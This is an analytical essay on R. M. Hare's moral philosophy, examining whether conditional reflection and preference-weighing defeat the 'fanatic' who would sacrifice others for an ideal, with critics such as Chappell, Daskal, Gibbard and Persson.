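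To represent someone's suffering, a person has to bring such facts to mind. Rønnow-Rasmussen, again following Persson, prefers to speak of representations rather than beliefs, because people can have beliefs without thinking about them. An official who once read an accurate report about a camp may sign deportation orders without representing any of what it said, even though he still believes it.

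Full representation also differs from distress. A visitor may feel faint at the sight of a patient's wound while the patient, under anaesthetic, feels nothing. An experienced nurse may understand a patient's agony very well and stay calm. Distress can also lead people to avoid learning more, since the visitor can relieve his by looking away. Hare blurred this distinction when he wrote that people have not fully represented another person's situation if they do not feel the preference as intensely as that person does. Taken literally, this would mean that the calm nurse has not fully represented the patient's situation. His argument requires only that her conditional preference be as strong as the patient's, however calm she feels.

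Sympathy, a concern for another person for her own sake, is different again. A torturer may know precisely what hurts his victim and have no sympathy for her. He is still not a counterexample to conditional reflection, because the principle requires only a preference about himself, and he very likely prefers that nobody torture him if he were in her position. If he then asks what he ought to do, universalizability requires him to treat her case the same way, but a torturer who never asks remains an amoralist. If Hare included sympathy in full representation, he would invite the charge of circularity, since it would be no surprise if people who fully sympathized with their victims stopped harming them.

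### A truth about concepts or about people

On a conceptual reading, conditional reflection has no exceptions, so someone who does not mind the prospect of being in his victim's place and suffering as she does does not fully know what her suffering is like, whatever else he can tell us about it. On a psychological reading, the principle is that people who vividly represent another person's suffering to themselves generally come to have the matching preference. We would then have to find out how often this happens and how strong the acquired preference is.

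Hare needs the conceptual reading, because a generalization about most people would still leave room for the informed fanatic of 1963. He also needs the acquired preference to be exactly as strong as the victim's. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human psychology always produced such a match, especially since people often give too little weight even to pain they expect to feel themselves. Gibbard treated it as an empirical question whether the principle fails for some rational preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that Hare insisted the question was analytic, to be settled by the meanings of the terms.

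It is hard to say why the principle should be analytic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if my being Napoleon really is a possible situation, it is puzzling that logic should determine my attitude towards it. Hare could make the principle true by definition, because he applies it only to the sense of "know" that moral thinking demands. An interrogator who knows in the everyday sense what his prisoner is going through, but would not mind going through it in her place, would then lack this special knowledge. But Hare would have to explain why a moral thinker needs it, when everyday knowledge already includes every fact about the prisoner.

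Rabinowicz suggests a third reading, on which conditional reflection is a requirement of rationality for people whose preferences are ideally integrated. He compares it with the principle that if I know what I would believe in some situation, I should now hold matching beliefs on the condition that the situation arises. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates this principle, and thinks the situation has some chance of arising, can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Rabinowicz once hoped to find a similar argument about preferences, but it would not work for Hare's cases, because the probability that I will occupy exactly another person's position is zero and so nobody can offer me the bets.

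This reading is more plausible than the conceptual one, but it would change what Hare can say about the fanatic. A man who knew all about his victims and did not acquire their preferences would be irrational rather than ignorant, so telling him more about them would not help.

### Preferences that nobody feels

Even if Hare is right about suffering, his argument must cover everything people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sufferer is bound to feel the desire to escape, whereas many desires are evident only in how people think and act. A woman may want her children to grow up in her religion, yet go weeks without feeling anything in particular about it. A stranger can know that she wants this and what she would give up for it. If he does not mind what would happen to the children if he were in her position, it is not obvious that he has failed to grasp some experience.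 People also disown some of the preferences they would have in other circumstances because they think those preferences corrupt, and Hare's treatment of suffering does not explain why they would be wrong to do so.

The problem is sharpest for external preferences, which concern things outside a person's own experience. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses Mane Hajdin's example of a man who wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts, even if he will never know about them. Hajdin argued that critical thinking requires us to imagine what it is like for this man to have his preference satisfied or frustrated. Since the man will never know which has happened, it is the same for him either way, and Hajdin concluded that we acquire no preference from him. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Hare's principle concerns the preference, not the feeling of having it frustrated, and that it does not exempt external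 preferences.

This answer seems right as an interpretation of Hare. But Hajdin's example shows that the principle extends much further than Hare's reason for it in the case of suffering. Someone unmoved by the prospect of agony may have failed to grasp what agony is like. There is no such failure when the man's experience would be the same whether or not he got what he wanted. In such cases, Hare can rely only on the prescriptive "I".

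Hare faced a similar problem in explaining how one person could occupy several people's positions in turn, and he suggested that the person might suppose he was going to *dream* of being in each of them. This helps us think about suffering, since a man who expected to dream tonight, in full detail, that he was one of his own victims would have good reason to dread it. But in a reply to the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Saja, *Odwracanie ról. Odpowiedź na artykuł Krzysztofa Saji* (2010), Rabinowicz objects that Hare assumes only subjective experience matters. That is Hare's personal view, and it cannot settle how far conditional reflection applies. A mother on a deportation train, for example, wants her children to survive, and a dream in which they seemed to survive would not give her that.

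Hare was uneasy about external preferences and left the question of how to treat them unresolved in *Moral Thinking*, although he believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports that he later hesitated to exclude them partly because of the fanatic, whose ideal is itself an external preference. Hare also required moral thinkers to correct the preferences they take on from others. According to Coetzee, they must take on only those that the other person would keep if he were perfectly prudent. A heroin addict may crave a dose today and know that he will soon regret taking it. Someone who imagines being the addict should take on the preference the addict would have after giving his later regret its full weight. This seems sensible, but it means that a moral thinker who fully knows what someone wants will not always form a preference that matches what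 that person wants at the moment.

If Hare had applied the principle only to suffering, where it is most convincing, it would not cover some of the worst things that fanatics do. Suppose that a fanatic kills people painlessly in their sleep, without their ever suspecting it. They want very much to go on living, but they do not suffer. The fanatic could know everything about their experience and find nothing in it to dread. To show that he must acquire their preference for staying alive, Hare needs the principle to hold even for preferences whose frustration nobody feels.

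## Can the fanatic understand a preference and still reject it?

According to the principle of conditional reflection, nobody can fully know what another person wants without wanting the same thing to happen if he were that person. A counterexample would be someone who fully understands a preference and still rejects it. Hare's critics have suggested a Nazi, Socrates, and anyone who has imagined being a racist.

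### The Nazi and the imagined racist

In his blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, Richard Chappell (2008) describes a Nazi who has imagined being Jewish. The Nazi sees that he would feel unjustly abused and would oppose the Final Solution. He says he would be misguided and that "such unpatriotic preferences should not be given normative weight". He makes no exception for himself, because he wants Nazism to prevail even if he were Jewish and hated it.

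Chappell first accused Hare of confusing hypothetical preferences with conditional ones. The Nazi would want the killing to stop if he were Jewish, but he does not now want it to stop for the case in which he is Jewish. Chappell compares this with belief. A man can see that he would believe the earth was flat if he had grown up in a sect that taught it. It does not follow that he thinks the earth would then be flat.

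After someone pointed out to Chappell that Hare had carefully distinguished the two, he added a note to the post accepting this. He still found conditional reflection implausible, but the Nazi is a poor counterexample to it, since Hare can reply that the Nazi has not imagined being Jewish vividly enough, and few of us could be confident that he has.

Chappell gives a better example when he imagines himself having racist preferences. He does not want anyone to satisfy or respect them, and would much rather his racist counterpart met a greater variety of people and perhaps changed his attitudes. "We are all 'fanatics' in this sense, and rightly so," he writes. A former member of a racist movement is a stronger example, because he remembers having the preferences he now rejects. It would be odd to tell him that he rejects them only because he does not know what it is like to have them.

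Hare could reply that such a person does acquire the racist preference for the imagined case, but that his other preferences outweigh it. If so, his not wanting the racist to get his way, all things considered, does not show that he lacks that preference. Testing this reply requires a case with no competing preferences. Suppose a racist wants the last copy of a hateful pamphlet to survive in a sealed vault that nobody will ever open. He will never learn whether it survives, and keeping it takes no money or effort. Hare's principle implies that anyone who fully represents this man's preference must at least slightly want the pamphlet to survive in the case where he is that man. Many people would not want this even slightly. Hare can insist that they have not fully represented the preference, but his only evidence would be that they do not share it.

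The example works so well partly because the racist in it does not suffer. Suppose that he is miserable whenever he sees a black family on his street. Chappell could want the misery to end in the case where he is this man, without wanting the family to leave. He could hope instead that the man gets to know his neighbours. A person can take the racist's distress seriously while rejecting his view about who should live on the street.

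Dom, a reader of the post, defended Hare differently, arguing that the Nazi has not really universalized his judgement because he gives some people's interests less weight than others'. Chappell replied that this builds utilitarianism into the definition of universalizability. Gale supports Chappell in *Hare's Error*, pointing out that universalizability requires us only to treat like cases alike, so a person may give one party's preferences extra weight if he does the same in every relevantly similar case. Hare's 1981 argument does not depend on Dom's reading. As Oliveira observes, universalizability means much the same in both of Hare's books, and equal consideration comes from combining it with conditional reflection.

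### Socrates and his friends

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a similar objection with a more attractive character, and Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses it at length. Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he believes it is the only virtuous thing to do. His friends do not want him to, and their combined preferences may well be stronger than his. He realizes that if he were one of them, he would want to prevent it. According to Pettit and Smith, this would not move him, because he would conclude that in their position he would be less alert to what virtue requires.

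Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this objection misunderstands Hare. He agrees with David McNaughton, who pointed out that critical thinking excludes moral convictions, so Socrates cannot appeal to the virtue of the act. He adds that Pettit and Smith have Socrates make up his mind first and consult his friends' preferences afterwards. On Hare's account, Socrates has to represent those preferences to himself before he decides.

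McNaughton is right about the rules of critical thinking. But those rules limit only the reasons Socrates can give. He could stop talking about virtue and simply prefer that people in his position drink the hemlock, whatever their friends want. Whether he would still be unmoved by his friends' wishes depends on whether the principle of conditional reflection is true. Rønnow-Rasmussen assumes it is when he answers Pettit and Smith, though he later argues that Hare has not established it.

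The friends also want Socrates to live for more than one reason. They think he should not die, and they will grieve if he does. Socrates can attribute their opinion to poor moral judgement, but he cannot dismiss their grief that way. If he drinks the hemlock and is indifferent to the grief he would feel in their position, it is more tempting to say that he does not understand what he is doing to them.

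### False beliefs and bad values

Steven Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, finds an important problem in Hare's argument and defends a more restricted version, which leaves people some critical distance from what others prescribe. They might need that distance when a prescription rests on a false belief. Suppose a lawyer knows that a condemned prisoner is innocent, but a spectator believes he is guilty and says he ought to hang. The lawyer can see that she would say the same if she had only the spectator's information. But she has no reason to want the prisoner to hang in the case where she is the spectator, since he would still be innocent.

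Now suppose everybody agrees on the facts. The prisoner is a pickpocket, and the spectator wants him hanged because he thinks a thief's life is worth nothing. If the lawyer had the spectator's values, she would want the prisoner hanged too. But if she thinks those values are bad, she will reject the spectator's judgement much as she rejected the one based on a mistake about guilt.

Hare accepted part of this. He borrowed the philosopher Richard Brandt's idea of "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people expose their desires to logic and the facts, and counted only the preferences that would survive it. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of a man who wants to spend his winter holiday in the south of Sweden because he hopes to go cross-country skiing, although it seldom snows there. Someone who knows this can discount the man's wish to go, because he would give it up if he were better informed.

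However, this correction fits badly with conditional reflection, and Daskal has doubts about combining the two. Conditional reflection starts from what it is like to have a preference, but the preference someone would have after cognitive psychotherapy may be one he has never had. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports Peter Sandøe's example of people in Denmark who refuse to give blood because they are afraid of catching AIDS. They would agree if they understood how clinics take blood, but some of them may never understand it. However well we know what it is like to be one of these people, we will find fear and refusal, and no wish to give blood. If we count only the wish they would have if informed, we satisfy a preference that nobody has. Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to agree with Sandøe that we should sometimes count the actual preference, though he notes that Hare never said what he would do in such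 a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that correcting people's preferences in this way gives indefinite scope to paternalism.

People can have good reason to reject even their own future preferences. Ingmar Persson argued that someone who expects to want something different later should ask why. If he will want it because his view of the situation will have become narrower or more confused, it would be imprudent to give way to that preference now. For example, a man who expects to want to drive home after a long party is wise to give his car keys to a friend beforehand.

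The same is true of beliefs, to which Rabinowicz compared preferences. The man with the car keys may know that at midnight he will believe he is fit to drive, but he would be foolish to conclude that he will be fit. We usually defer to what we would believe in another situation only if we think we would be in at least as good a position to judge. The comparison with belief therefore supports a restricted principle better than it supports Hare's.

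Daskal keeps a restricted version of the principle. It applies to people's inclinations to prescribe, and we have to take over only those that we consider well informed about values. This can mean giving people's interests more weight than they do themselves. Daskal mentions people who do not recognize their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them. Suppose a servant has learned from childhood that her comfort does not matter, and asks for nothing. Her employer may have to take over the inclinations she would have if she valued herself properly.

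The restricted principle still limits what people can sincerely judge. Hare's creditor, for example, wants to put his debtor into prison, but knows that in the debtor's position he would be inclined to prescribe that nobody imprison him. To set this inclination aside, he has to say what is wrong with it, and he cannot say that the debtor values his freedom too highly if he values his own just as much. Daskal does not think such an argument leads to utilitarianism by itself, but he thinks it can contribute to a larger case. Gibbard and the economist John Harsanyi defend moral rules by asking what people would have agreed to before they knew which positions they would occupy. Someone who objects to such a rule, when told that he would have agreed to it, may answer that this hypothetical agreement does not bind him now. Daskal's restricted argument is meant to block that answer.

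However, the restriction considerably weakens Hare's argument against the Nazi. The Nazi already believes that his victims condemn what he does because they value Jewish lives too highly. If he has to adopt only the judgements he considers well informed about values, he can refuse to adopt theirs. We may find his explanation appalling, but he would accept it about himself if he turned out to be Jewish.

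On Hare's premises, the Nazi cannot fully understand his victims' judgements and still set them aside as bad values. Hare holds that a prescription expresses a preference, and that nobody can fully represent a preference while keeping the critical distance needed to disown it. The Nazi therefore acquires preferences that match his victims' judgements, and he has to weigh these against his ideal. Daskal treats prescriptions differently, but he is unsure whether people can take critical distance from preferences. If they cannot, Hare's argument holds for the victims' preferences and fails only for their judgements.

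### Gibbard's dilemma

In *Hare and Critics* (1988), a collection of essays on *Moral Thinking* with Hare's replies, Gibbard worked out what Hare's analysis of "ought" implies. Daskal bases his own reconstruction on Gibbard's essay and notes Hare's comment that Gibbard, unlike many writers, "gets me right". Hare was praising Gibbard's account of his argument, but he did not accept all the conclusions Gibbard drew from it.

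Gibbard's difficulty concerns ideals and other external preferences, which are about something besides the person's own experiences. One person might rationally hold an ideal that another rationally lacks. Suppose two archangels know everything about everyone and never make a logical mistake. One wants a remote forest to remain wild even if nobody ever sees it, and the other wants people to cultivate all the land they can. If conditional reflection does not apply to ideals, each archangel can fully understand the other's ideal without acquiring it. Both will acquire the same preferences from the people who live near the forest, but each will add only his own ideal. They may then disagree about what ought to happen, although Hare said that fully informed and logical thinkers would always agree.

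One solution Gibbard suggests is to exclude external preferences from moral thinking as irrational. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, this would deprive Hare of his argument against the fanatic. Hare would instead have to show that it is irrational to have ideals at all, which would be hard because he thought reason has to accept a great many preferences as they are. Excluding external preferences would also weaken his case for keeping promises to the dying, who will never know whether we kept them.

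Hare did not try to solve the problem of the fanatic by excluding external preferences. He answered that this would not remove every fanatic, since someone could be fanatical about his own experiences. He had set external preferences aside in *Moral Thinking* because he could not find a good way to avoid the counter-intuitive results of counting them.

*John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a Moral Apologetics summary of a book by Hare's son John, also a philosopher, says that R. M. Hare admitted he could not accommodate ideals within his theory. In *Moral Thinking* he was more hopeful, writing that a general theory of preferences was "beyond my grasp at the moment". This is a serious gap in an argument against fanatics, because their ideals are external preferences. If Hare counts ideals, he needs conditional reflection to hold for external preferences, where it is least convincing,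 but if he leaves them out, he cannot weigh the fanatic's ideal against the preferences of its victims.

### Can the victim be mistaken?

Chappell's Nazi calls his victims' preferences misguided, but it is not clear that Hare's theory allows him to. Peter Singer thought it does not. In *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, Singer (1990) agrees with J. L. Mackie that the meanings of words do not require anyone to become a utilitarian. But he argues that Hare can still reach utilitarianism by adding some arguments from Mackie, who is best known for denying that there are objective values. As Chappell reports it, Singer's argument about the fanatic relies on Hare's non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. If that view is right, no ideal is intrinsically superior to any other preference, so the fanatic cannot claim that his ideal is true and his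 victims' preferences are mistaken.

Chappell accepts this, but asks whether the fanatic ever needed to make such a claim. A non-cognitivist does not think preferences need justification. The fanatic can therefore drop the word "misguided" and simply prefer that certain other preferences be thwarted, including any he would have if he were Jewish. Chappell admits that this preference may be uncomfortable to hold sincerely. But if the fanatic is willing to hold it, Chappell cannot see what error Hare could accuse him of.

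This seems to me a correct answer to Singer. If no preference is intrinsically better than another, the fanatic loses one reason for ignoring his victims, but he does not gain a reason to give their preferences equal weight. He could accept that premise and still care only about his own preferences. Hare needs conditional reflection to get from the premise to equal weight.

Oliveira, by contrast, argues that the fanatic needs objective truth. Besides the case of the Betas, he considers a Nazi who has to judge anti-Nazis persecuting Nazis for the sake of their own ideal. If the Nazi says they would be right, he treats opposing ideals as valid for the groups that hold them, and Oliveira thinks nobody can be both this kind of relativist and a fanatic. If the Nazi says they would be wrong, he must, like the Betas, either be inconsistent or claim objective truth for his ideal, perhaps by appealing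 to natural law, the will of God or a self-evident intuition. Oliveira puts the burden of proof on the Nazi because it is he who has to postulate moral facts.

Chappell's fanatic avoids this choice because he prescribes that Nazis prevail over anti-Nazis even in cases where he is an anti-Nazi. This is not relativism, since he does not think his opponents would be right. Universalizability requires only that we treat different people alike when their cases are the same. Oliveira's argument would work if universalizability also required us to treat different ideals alike.

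Still, many real fanatics believe that God or nature is on their side, and Oliveira's argument shows where Hare disagrees with them. A man who thinks that God commands him to kill unbelievers regards their objections as false, much as the lawyer regards the spectator's belief that the prisoner is guilty. He can admit that he would object too if he were an unbeliever. A fuller description of their point of view will not help, because he already expects people who reject God to see things that way. Hare would first have to persuade him that there are no moral facts. Oliveira does not attempt this, and says only that the fanatic depends on moral realism and that Hare rejects it.

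### Suffering, opinions and the wish to live

The objections of Chappell and Daskal are most convincing when the victims' preferences rest on moral opinions. A person who rejects an opinion can usually explain why someone in a different position would hold it, and his explanation may show that he understands it well. But suffering, such as a prisoner's thirst, is not an opinion, so the camp commander cannot call it misguided. Chappell himself allows that a vivid appreciation of suffering arguably involves some aversion to it.

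We do not dismiss suffering because it rests on a false belief. Suppose the army wrongly informs a woman that her son is dead. A friend who knows he is alive will not share her wish to arrange a funeral, and would not want one held if she were in the woman's place. But the friend will want the grief to end, and will hurry to tell her the truth. The mistake gives the friend a reason to discount the wish for a funeral, but not the grief. So a fanatic who says his victims suffer only because they have the wrong values has not explained why their suffering should not count.

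Hare could try to protect his argument by narrowing conditional reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sympathetic" use of "I", on which supposing that I am someone else commits me to giving full weight to that person's preferences about his own experiences. The racist's misery would then count, but his views about who should live on his street would not, which would answer Chappell. But the encyclopedia calls this choice embarrassing for Hare, who wanted to derive a precise theory from the logic of the concepts. Nothing in the ordinary meaning of "I" seems to favour the sympathetic use. This use would also leave out a person's wish to live when a fanatic kills her painlessly in her sleep.

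The encyclopedia also describes an "egocentric" use, which would cover a person's preferences about himself even if he never learns whether they are satisfied, such as the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a big funeral. The sleeping victim's wish would count on this reading, since she wants *herself* to go on living. But so would some of the preferences that Chappell wants to reject. A racist who wants *his own* street to stay white has a preference about himself, and a Nazi could say that he wants *his own* nation to be pure.

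The wish to live is the hardest case for both sides. Most people want to live without first deciding that their lives are valuable, so Daskal's restriction does not obviously allow the Nazi to set his victim's wish aside by saying that she overestimates the value of her life. Chappell's fanatic does not need to find a mistake. He can say that he would want to live if he were in her place, and that he now wants someone to thwart that wish. If she dies in her sleep, we cannot point to any suffering that he has failed to imagine. Hare would have to say that even a Nazi who can tell us exactly what she would give up to stay alive does not really know how much she wants to live.

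## Weighing an ideal against the preferences of its victims

Even if Hare is right about conditional reflection, a fanatic who fully represents his victims' wishes to himself has conflicting preferences, one for his ideal and others against the harm it does. Hare still has to explain how the fanatic gets from these preferences to a judgement about what he ought to do.

### From preferences to a verdict

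Hare treats the conflict as one within a single person. In a passage that Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, Hare writes that "both the conflicting preferences are mine", so the fanatic will deal with them as he deals with any two preferences of his own. People do this every day, as when they want a cigarette and also want to give up smoking. According to Hare, what someone prefers all in all is a function of his separate preferences and their intensities "and of nothing else".

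The fanatic's ideal counts as one of the preferences to be weighed. Suppose, in invented units, that he wants a heretic to die for her beliefs with a strength of 50, and she wants to live with a strength of 90. Once he fully represents her position to himself, he also prefers, with a strength of 90, that he should live if he were in her place. This outweighs his ideal by 40, so he cannot sincerely say that she ought to die. If he had wanted her death with a strength of 120, his ideal would have outweighed that preference by 30.

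Where an ideal affects more people, Hare adds up the strengths. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the strengths of the preferences that the ideal would satisfy, and a₁, a₂ and so on the strengths of those it would frustrate. The ideal prevails only if

f₁ + f₂ + … > a₁ + a₂ + …

Hare gives the ideal no extra weight for being a moral conviction. Maclean objects that his procedure therefore ignores what moral conflicts are about. She describes a doctor whose patient wants to know the truth about his condition, although the doctor believes that hearing it would be bad for him. On Hare's method, the doctor compares how strong the preferences are for telling him and for keeping silent. Maclean likens this to tossing a coin, because the doctor gets an answer without considering his duties to be honest and to serve his patient's interests. Hare thinks that weighing preferences includes weighing moral convictions,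 since he regards a conviction as a kind of preference, but this will satisfy only people who already accept his account of moral judgement.

Hare gives equal preferences equal weight for the sake of fairness. He explains this in a reply to Mackie, included in R. G. Frey's essay collection *Utility and Rights* (1984). Mackie had accused him of merging separate people into one aggregate of purposes. Hare answered that a critical thinker imagines himself in each person's position in turn, then tries to balance their preferences fairly, as a judge does after hearing all the parties.

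### Adding up several people

Hare's argument about two people does not obviously justify adding together the preferences of several people. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses an objection by Persson about a motorist who wants to park where two cyclists want to leave their bicycles. The motorist's desire is stronger than either cyclist's, but not twice as strong. Suppose, similarly, that a fanatic's preference for suppressing a religious custom has a strength of 50, and two worshippers each have a preference of strength 30 for keeping it. The fanatic's preference is stronger than either worshipper's, and is outweighed, by 60 to 50, only if he adds theirs together.

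Persson points out that the two preferences the fanatic acquires concern different imagined situations, one in which he is the first worshipper and one in which he is the second. He cannot be both at once, so it is unclear why the two preferences should combine against his ideal. Hare replied that he could imagine a world in which the same events recur after long intervals and he is in a different position each time. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this changes the question, because the motorist wants to know what to do on one occasion when two people oppose him, not on two occasions.

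Persson suggests that the person deciding should ignore which of the people he is. The fanatic would then have one chance in three of a satisfaction of 50, worth about 17 on average, and two chances in three of a satisfaction of 30, worth 20, so he should let the custom continue. This is a reasonable way to be fair, but it goes beyond Hare's three principles of universalizability, prescriptivity and conditional reflection, which Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes are not enough to derive utilitarianism. Without a further principle, a fanatic could consistently override any number of people who each care less than he does. This would seldom help a murderer, since his victims usually want to live more than he wants them dead, but many persecutors take away things that people want less than life.

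### When numbers favour the ideal

Adding up preferences protects many victims against one fanatic, but it also helps a fanatic who has many supporters. Suppose that 50 million people mildly prefer their country to be rid of a small sect, each with a strength of 0.01. The government can achieve this only by killing the sect's 1,000 members, each of whom wants to live with a strength of 100. Although each victim's preference is ten thousand times as strong as each supporter's, the preferences for the ideal total 500,000 and those against it only 100,000.

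Hare described the fanatic who wins as a person with fantastically strong preferences, but nobody in this example has preferences that strong. The ideal can win just by having enough supporters. Including the preferences of the sect members' relatives and friends might change the result. If each member has ten relatives or friends who each want her to live with a strength of 50, they add another 500,000 to the sect's side, and the ideal loses by 600,000 to 500,000. With 70 million supporters, the ideal would win again.

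Victims who think critically must reach the same verdict, because Hare holds that all fully informed and logical thinkers agree. A member of the sect would have to take on the preferences of 50 million people who would like her gone, and conclude that the government ought to kill her. Unlike the Nazi of 1963, who consented to his own death for the sake of his ideal, she would have to consent to hers for an ideal she does not share, unless she took the amoralist's option of making no moral judgement about it.

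Mackie thought that gains to some people should not simply make up for disaster to others. He compared this to a single life, in which someone might make sure that no long period was too miserable, even if great satisfactions at other times would compensate for it. Hare replied that if this person is being prudent, the satisfactions do not really compensate him. By the same reasoning, if the supporters' mild satisfaction does not make up for 1,000 deaths, the numbers in the example must be wrong. But Hare cannot reject the numbers merely because he dislikes the result. However weak the supporters' preferences are, enough supporters will outweigh the victims.

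J. W. McGray suggested a different limit, under which a rational person could be a utilitarian in general but refuse to force large, uncompensated sacrifices on anyone. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that McGray defends this limit only by saying that it is not irrational. He also objects that it brings a moral intuition into critical thinking, where Hare allows none.

### Outweighed ideals

After weighing the preferences, the fanatic who wanted the heretic dead still wants her dead with a strength of 50. He gains an additional, stronger preference from Hare's argument, but he keeps the original one. He is no longer a fanatic in Hare's sense, but he still holds the ideal, even though other preferences outweigh it.

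This is also true of people who are not fanatics. Maclean describes a police marksman who can protect the people in a house only by shooting a postman who is about to set off a bomb unknowingly. If the marksman shoots, he does not stop caring about innocent life, and most of us would think worse of him if he did stop caring. Hare agreed that a well brought up person would look back on such an act with something like remorse.

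With the fanatic, however, it is alarming that the outweighed commitment survives, because the heretic is safe from him only as long as her preference outweighs those against her. If she falls ill and her desire to live drops to 40, his desire for her death, at 50, prevails. If she stays healthy but a second person wants her dead as much as he does, their combined 100 outweighs her 90.

The fanatic might lose interest in his ideal after imagining her life so vividly, as people sometimes do. But that would be a further psychological effect, which conditional reflection does not guarantee.

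### Hare on fantastic cases

When an ideal wins in an imagined case, Hare answers that the case is fantastic and that our intuitions about it prove little. People get their intuitions from their upbringing and past experience, which prepare them for situations they are likely to meet. If critical thinking conflicts with those intuitions in an unlikely situation, a well brought up person will be shocked, whether or not the result is correct. Hare dismissed the case of the fanatical doctor as far-fetched. In his reply to Mackie, he complained more generally that bad arguments against utilitarianism rest largely on "contrived examples, or too simple treatment of real ones".

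The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Hare could handle a familiar example in which an American sheriff can prevent a mass lynching by having one suspect executed. Critical thinking may lead to the conclusion that sheriffs should be unable even to contemplate judicial murder, because those who do will cause more harm than good. Our horror at the execution is then no objection to critical thinking, since critical thinking justifies that horror.

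Hare's own example, in Frey's collection, is of Tom, who is consumed with desire for Ann, while she has only a marginal preference for refusing him just now. If we weighed only these two preferences, Tom's would outweigh Ann's. But Hare holds that Ann has a right to refuse and that the law should protect her, because a general principle forbidding rape serves everyone's interests better than any alternative. He could defend the sect in the same way. Governments misjudge how much support they have and how much harm they do, so a principle that forbids them to kill minorities will have better results than one that allows it when enough people approve.

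This is a good defence against the lone fanatic, since it is far-fetched to suppose that one man's wish for a pure nation is stronger than thousands of people's wish to live. It is weaker against a large group, because majorities that mildly dislike a minority are common. The example is unrealistic only in supposing that nothing but killing will satisfy the majority and that so few other people mind. Hare also cannot answer a pure fanatic with an everyday principle, because the pure fanatic is thinking critically and wants to know about this case. If the preferences for the ideal really do outweigh those against it, Hare has to agree that killing the sect would be right, and can add only that society should bring people up to find it unthinkable.

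Mackie and Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could keep both attitudes in mind at once. Hare saw no difficulty, since a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war at the same time. But according to the encyclopedia, a mere rule of thumb gives little protection against temptation. A politician who believes that the ban on persecution would lapse if enough people supported persecution has a motive to conclude that enough people do.

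### Comparing strengths between people

The worked examples assume that one scale measures everybody's preferences. In "Wrongness and Harm", Hare suggested that when a person has two conflicting desires, he acts on the more intense one. This doesn't let us compare the strength of two people's desires when they want different things.

Suppose a fanatic would give up five nights' sleep for his ideal but not six, and his victim would give up nine nights' sleep to stay in her home but not ten. If a night's sleep matters equally to both, her preference outweighs his by nine to five. If it matters twice as much to him, his preference outweighs hers by ten to nine. We can't determine from their choices alone which is the case.

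Hare thought he could solve this problem by turning comparisons between people into comparisons within one person. As Munzer reports, we ask what we would prefer if we were immediately put into each person's position with that person's preferences, and then compare the results as we compare our own preferences. But this works only if we take on each preference at exactly its original strength, and we have no separate way to check that we have.

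This matters for Hare's claim that real fanatics are impure. Suppose a fanatic imagines his victim's position as fully as he can and still wants to go ahead. He may not have fully represented how much she wants him to stop, or he may have done so and found that his ideal outweighs her preference. Hare would call him impure in the first case and right in the second, but he would behave the same way in both.

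Rough comparisons are good enough for many purposes. Nobody seriously doubts that a prisoner begging for his life wants it more than a passer-by wants some quiet. But when millions of people have very weak preferences, a small error in measuring each one makes a large difference. If each of the sect's 50 million opponents has a preference of 0.001 instead of 0.01, their total falls from 500,000 to 50,000 and the sect survives. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which figure was correct. According to the encyclopedia, we probably cannot always say whether someone who feels a desire warmly but does not act on it wants something more than someone who acts without feeling anything.

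Strength of desire may also be the wrong thing to measure. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 5 of John Hare's The Moral Gap* sets out the objection that giving priority to the stronger of two desires, regardless of whose it is, ignores how central each desire is to a person's life. A man who has built his life around his religion may still crave a drink more intensely than he has ever wanted to practise his faith. R. M. Hare's critics could use this objection on behalf of a persecuted believer, but a fanatic could use it too, since his ideal may be the centre of his life.

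Brandt similarly asked whether a sadistic wish that lasts an angry hour should count less than one that lasts a month, perhaps only 1/720 as much. If duration counts, an old man who has hated a minority for fifty years has an advantage over a child whose wish to live is only five years old. If it doesn't, a crowd's passing rage counts as much as a settled conviction of the same strength. Hare avoided the question in *Moral Thinking* with a simplifying assumption about prudence, an assumption he later thought he could do without.

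### Preferences that might not count

Hare could save the sect by refusing to count external preferences. Most of its opponents will never meet a member, so their 500,000 would be left out of the sum. But this rule would also exclude the victims' wishes for their children to survive.

Hare was reluctant to ignore people's preferences about things beyond their own experience. According to the encyclopedia, he discussed a machine, imagined by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, that gives people a stream of enjoyable illusions. Hare thought his theory had the advantage that it can give weight to people's preference for an ordinary life over being plugged into the machine. Someone who counts that preference needs a reason to ignore a preference about what kind of country one lives in.

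The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower restriction, under which utilitarians would leave out what he called antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or resentment. This would exclude the preferences of people who support persecution because they enjoy seeing a minority suffer. It would not obviously exclude those of the pure fanatic, who may take no pleasure in the suffering and would accept the same treatment for himself. The doctor who insists on prolonging his patient's life, for example, bears him no malice. If Hare adopted this restriction, he would also have to explain why malice matters, since critical thinking is supposed to ignore the content of preferences.

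Brandt's test of whether a preference would survive logic and the facts suits Hare's theory better, because it does not require judging what people want. Many of the sect's opponents may believe, for example, that its members poison wells. If more than four in five of the opponents would stop wanting to be rid of the sect once they learned the truth, fewer than ten million would remain and the ideal would be outweighed. The victims' wish to live does not depend on a mistake like this, so it would probably survive the test.

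But it would not remove every hostile preference. Brandt thought it could eliminate even some intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that Hare went so far, since Hare wrote that there remains "an irreducible and large minimum of sheer autonomous preferences" which rational thinking can only accept. Hare also held that we should give equal weight to bizarre preferences that pass the test, because they matter to the people who have them. If someone believes nothing false about the sect and simply prefers a country with one religion, that preference might well pass.

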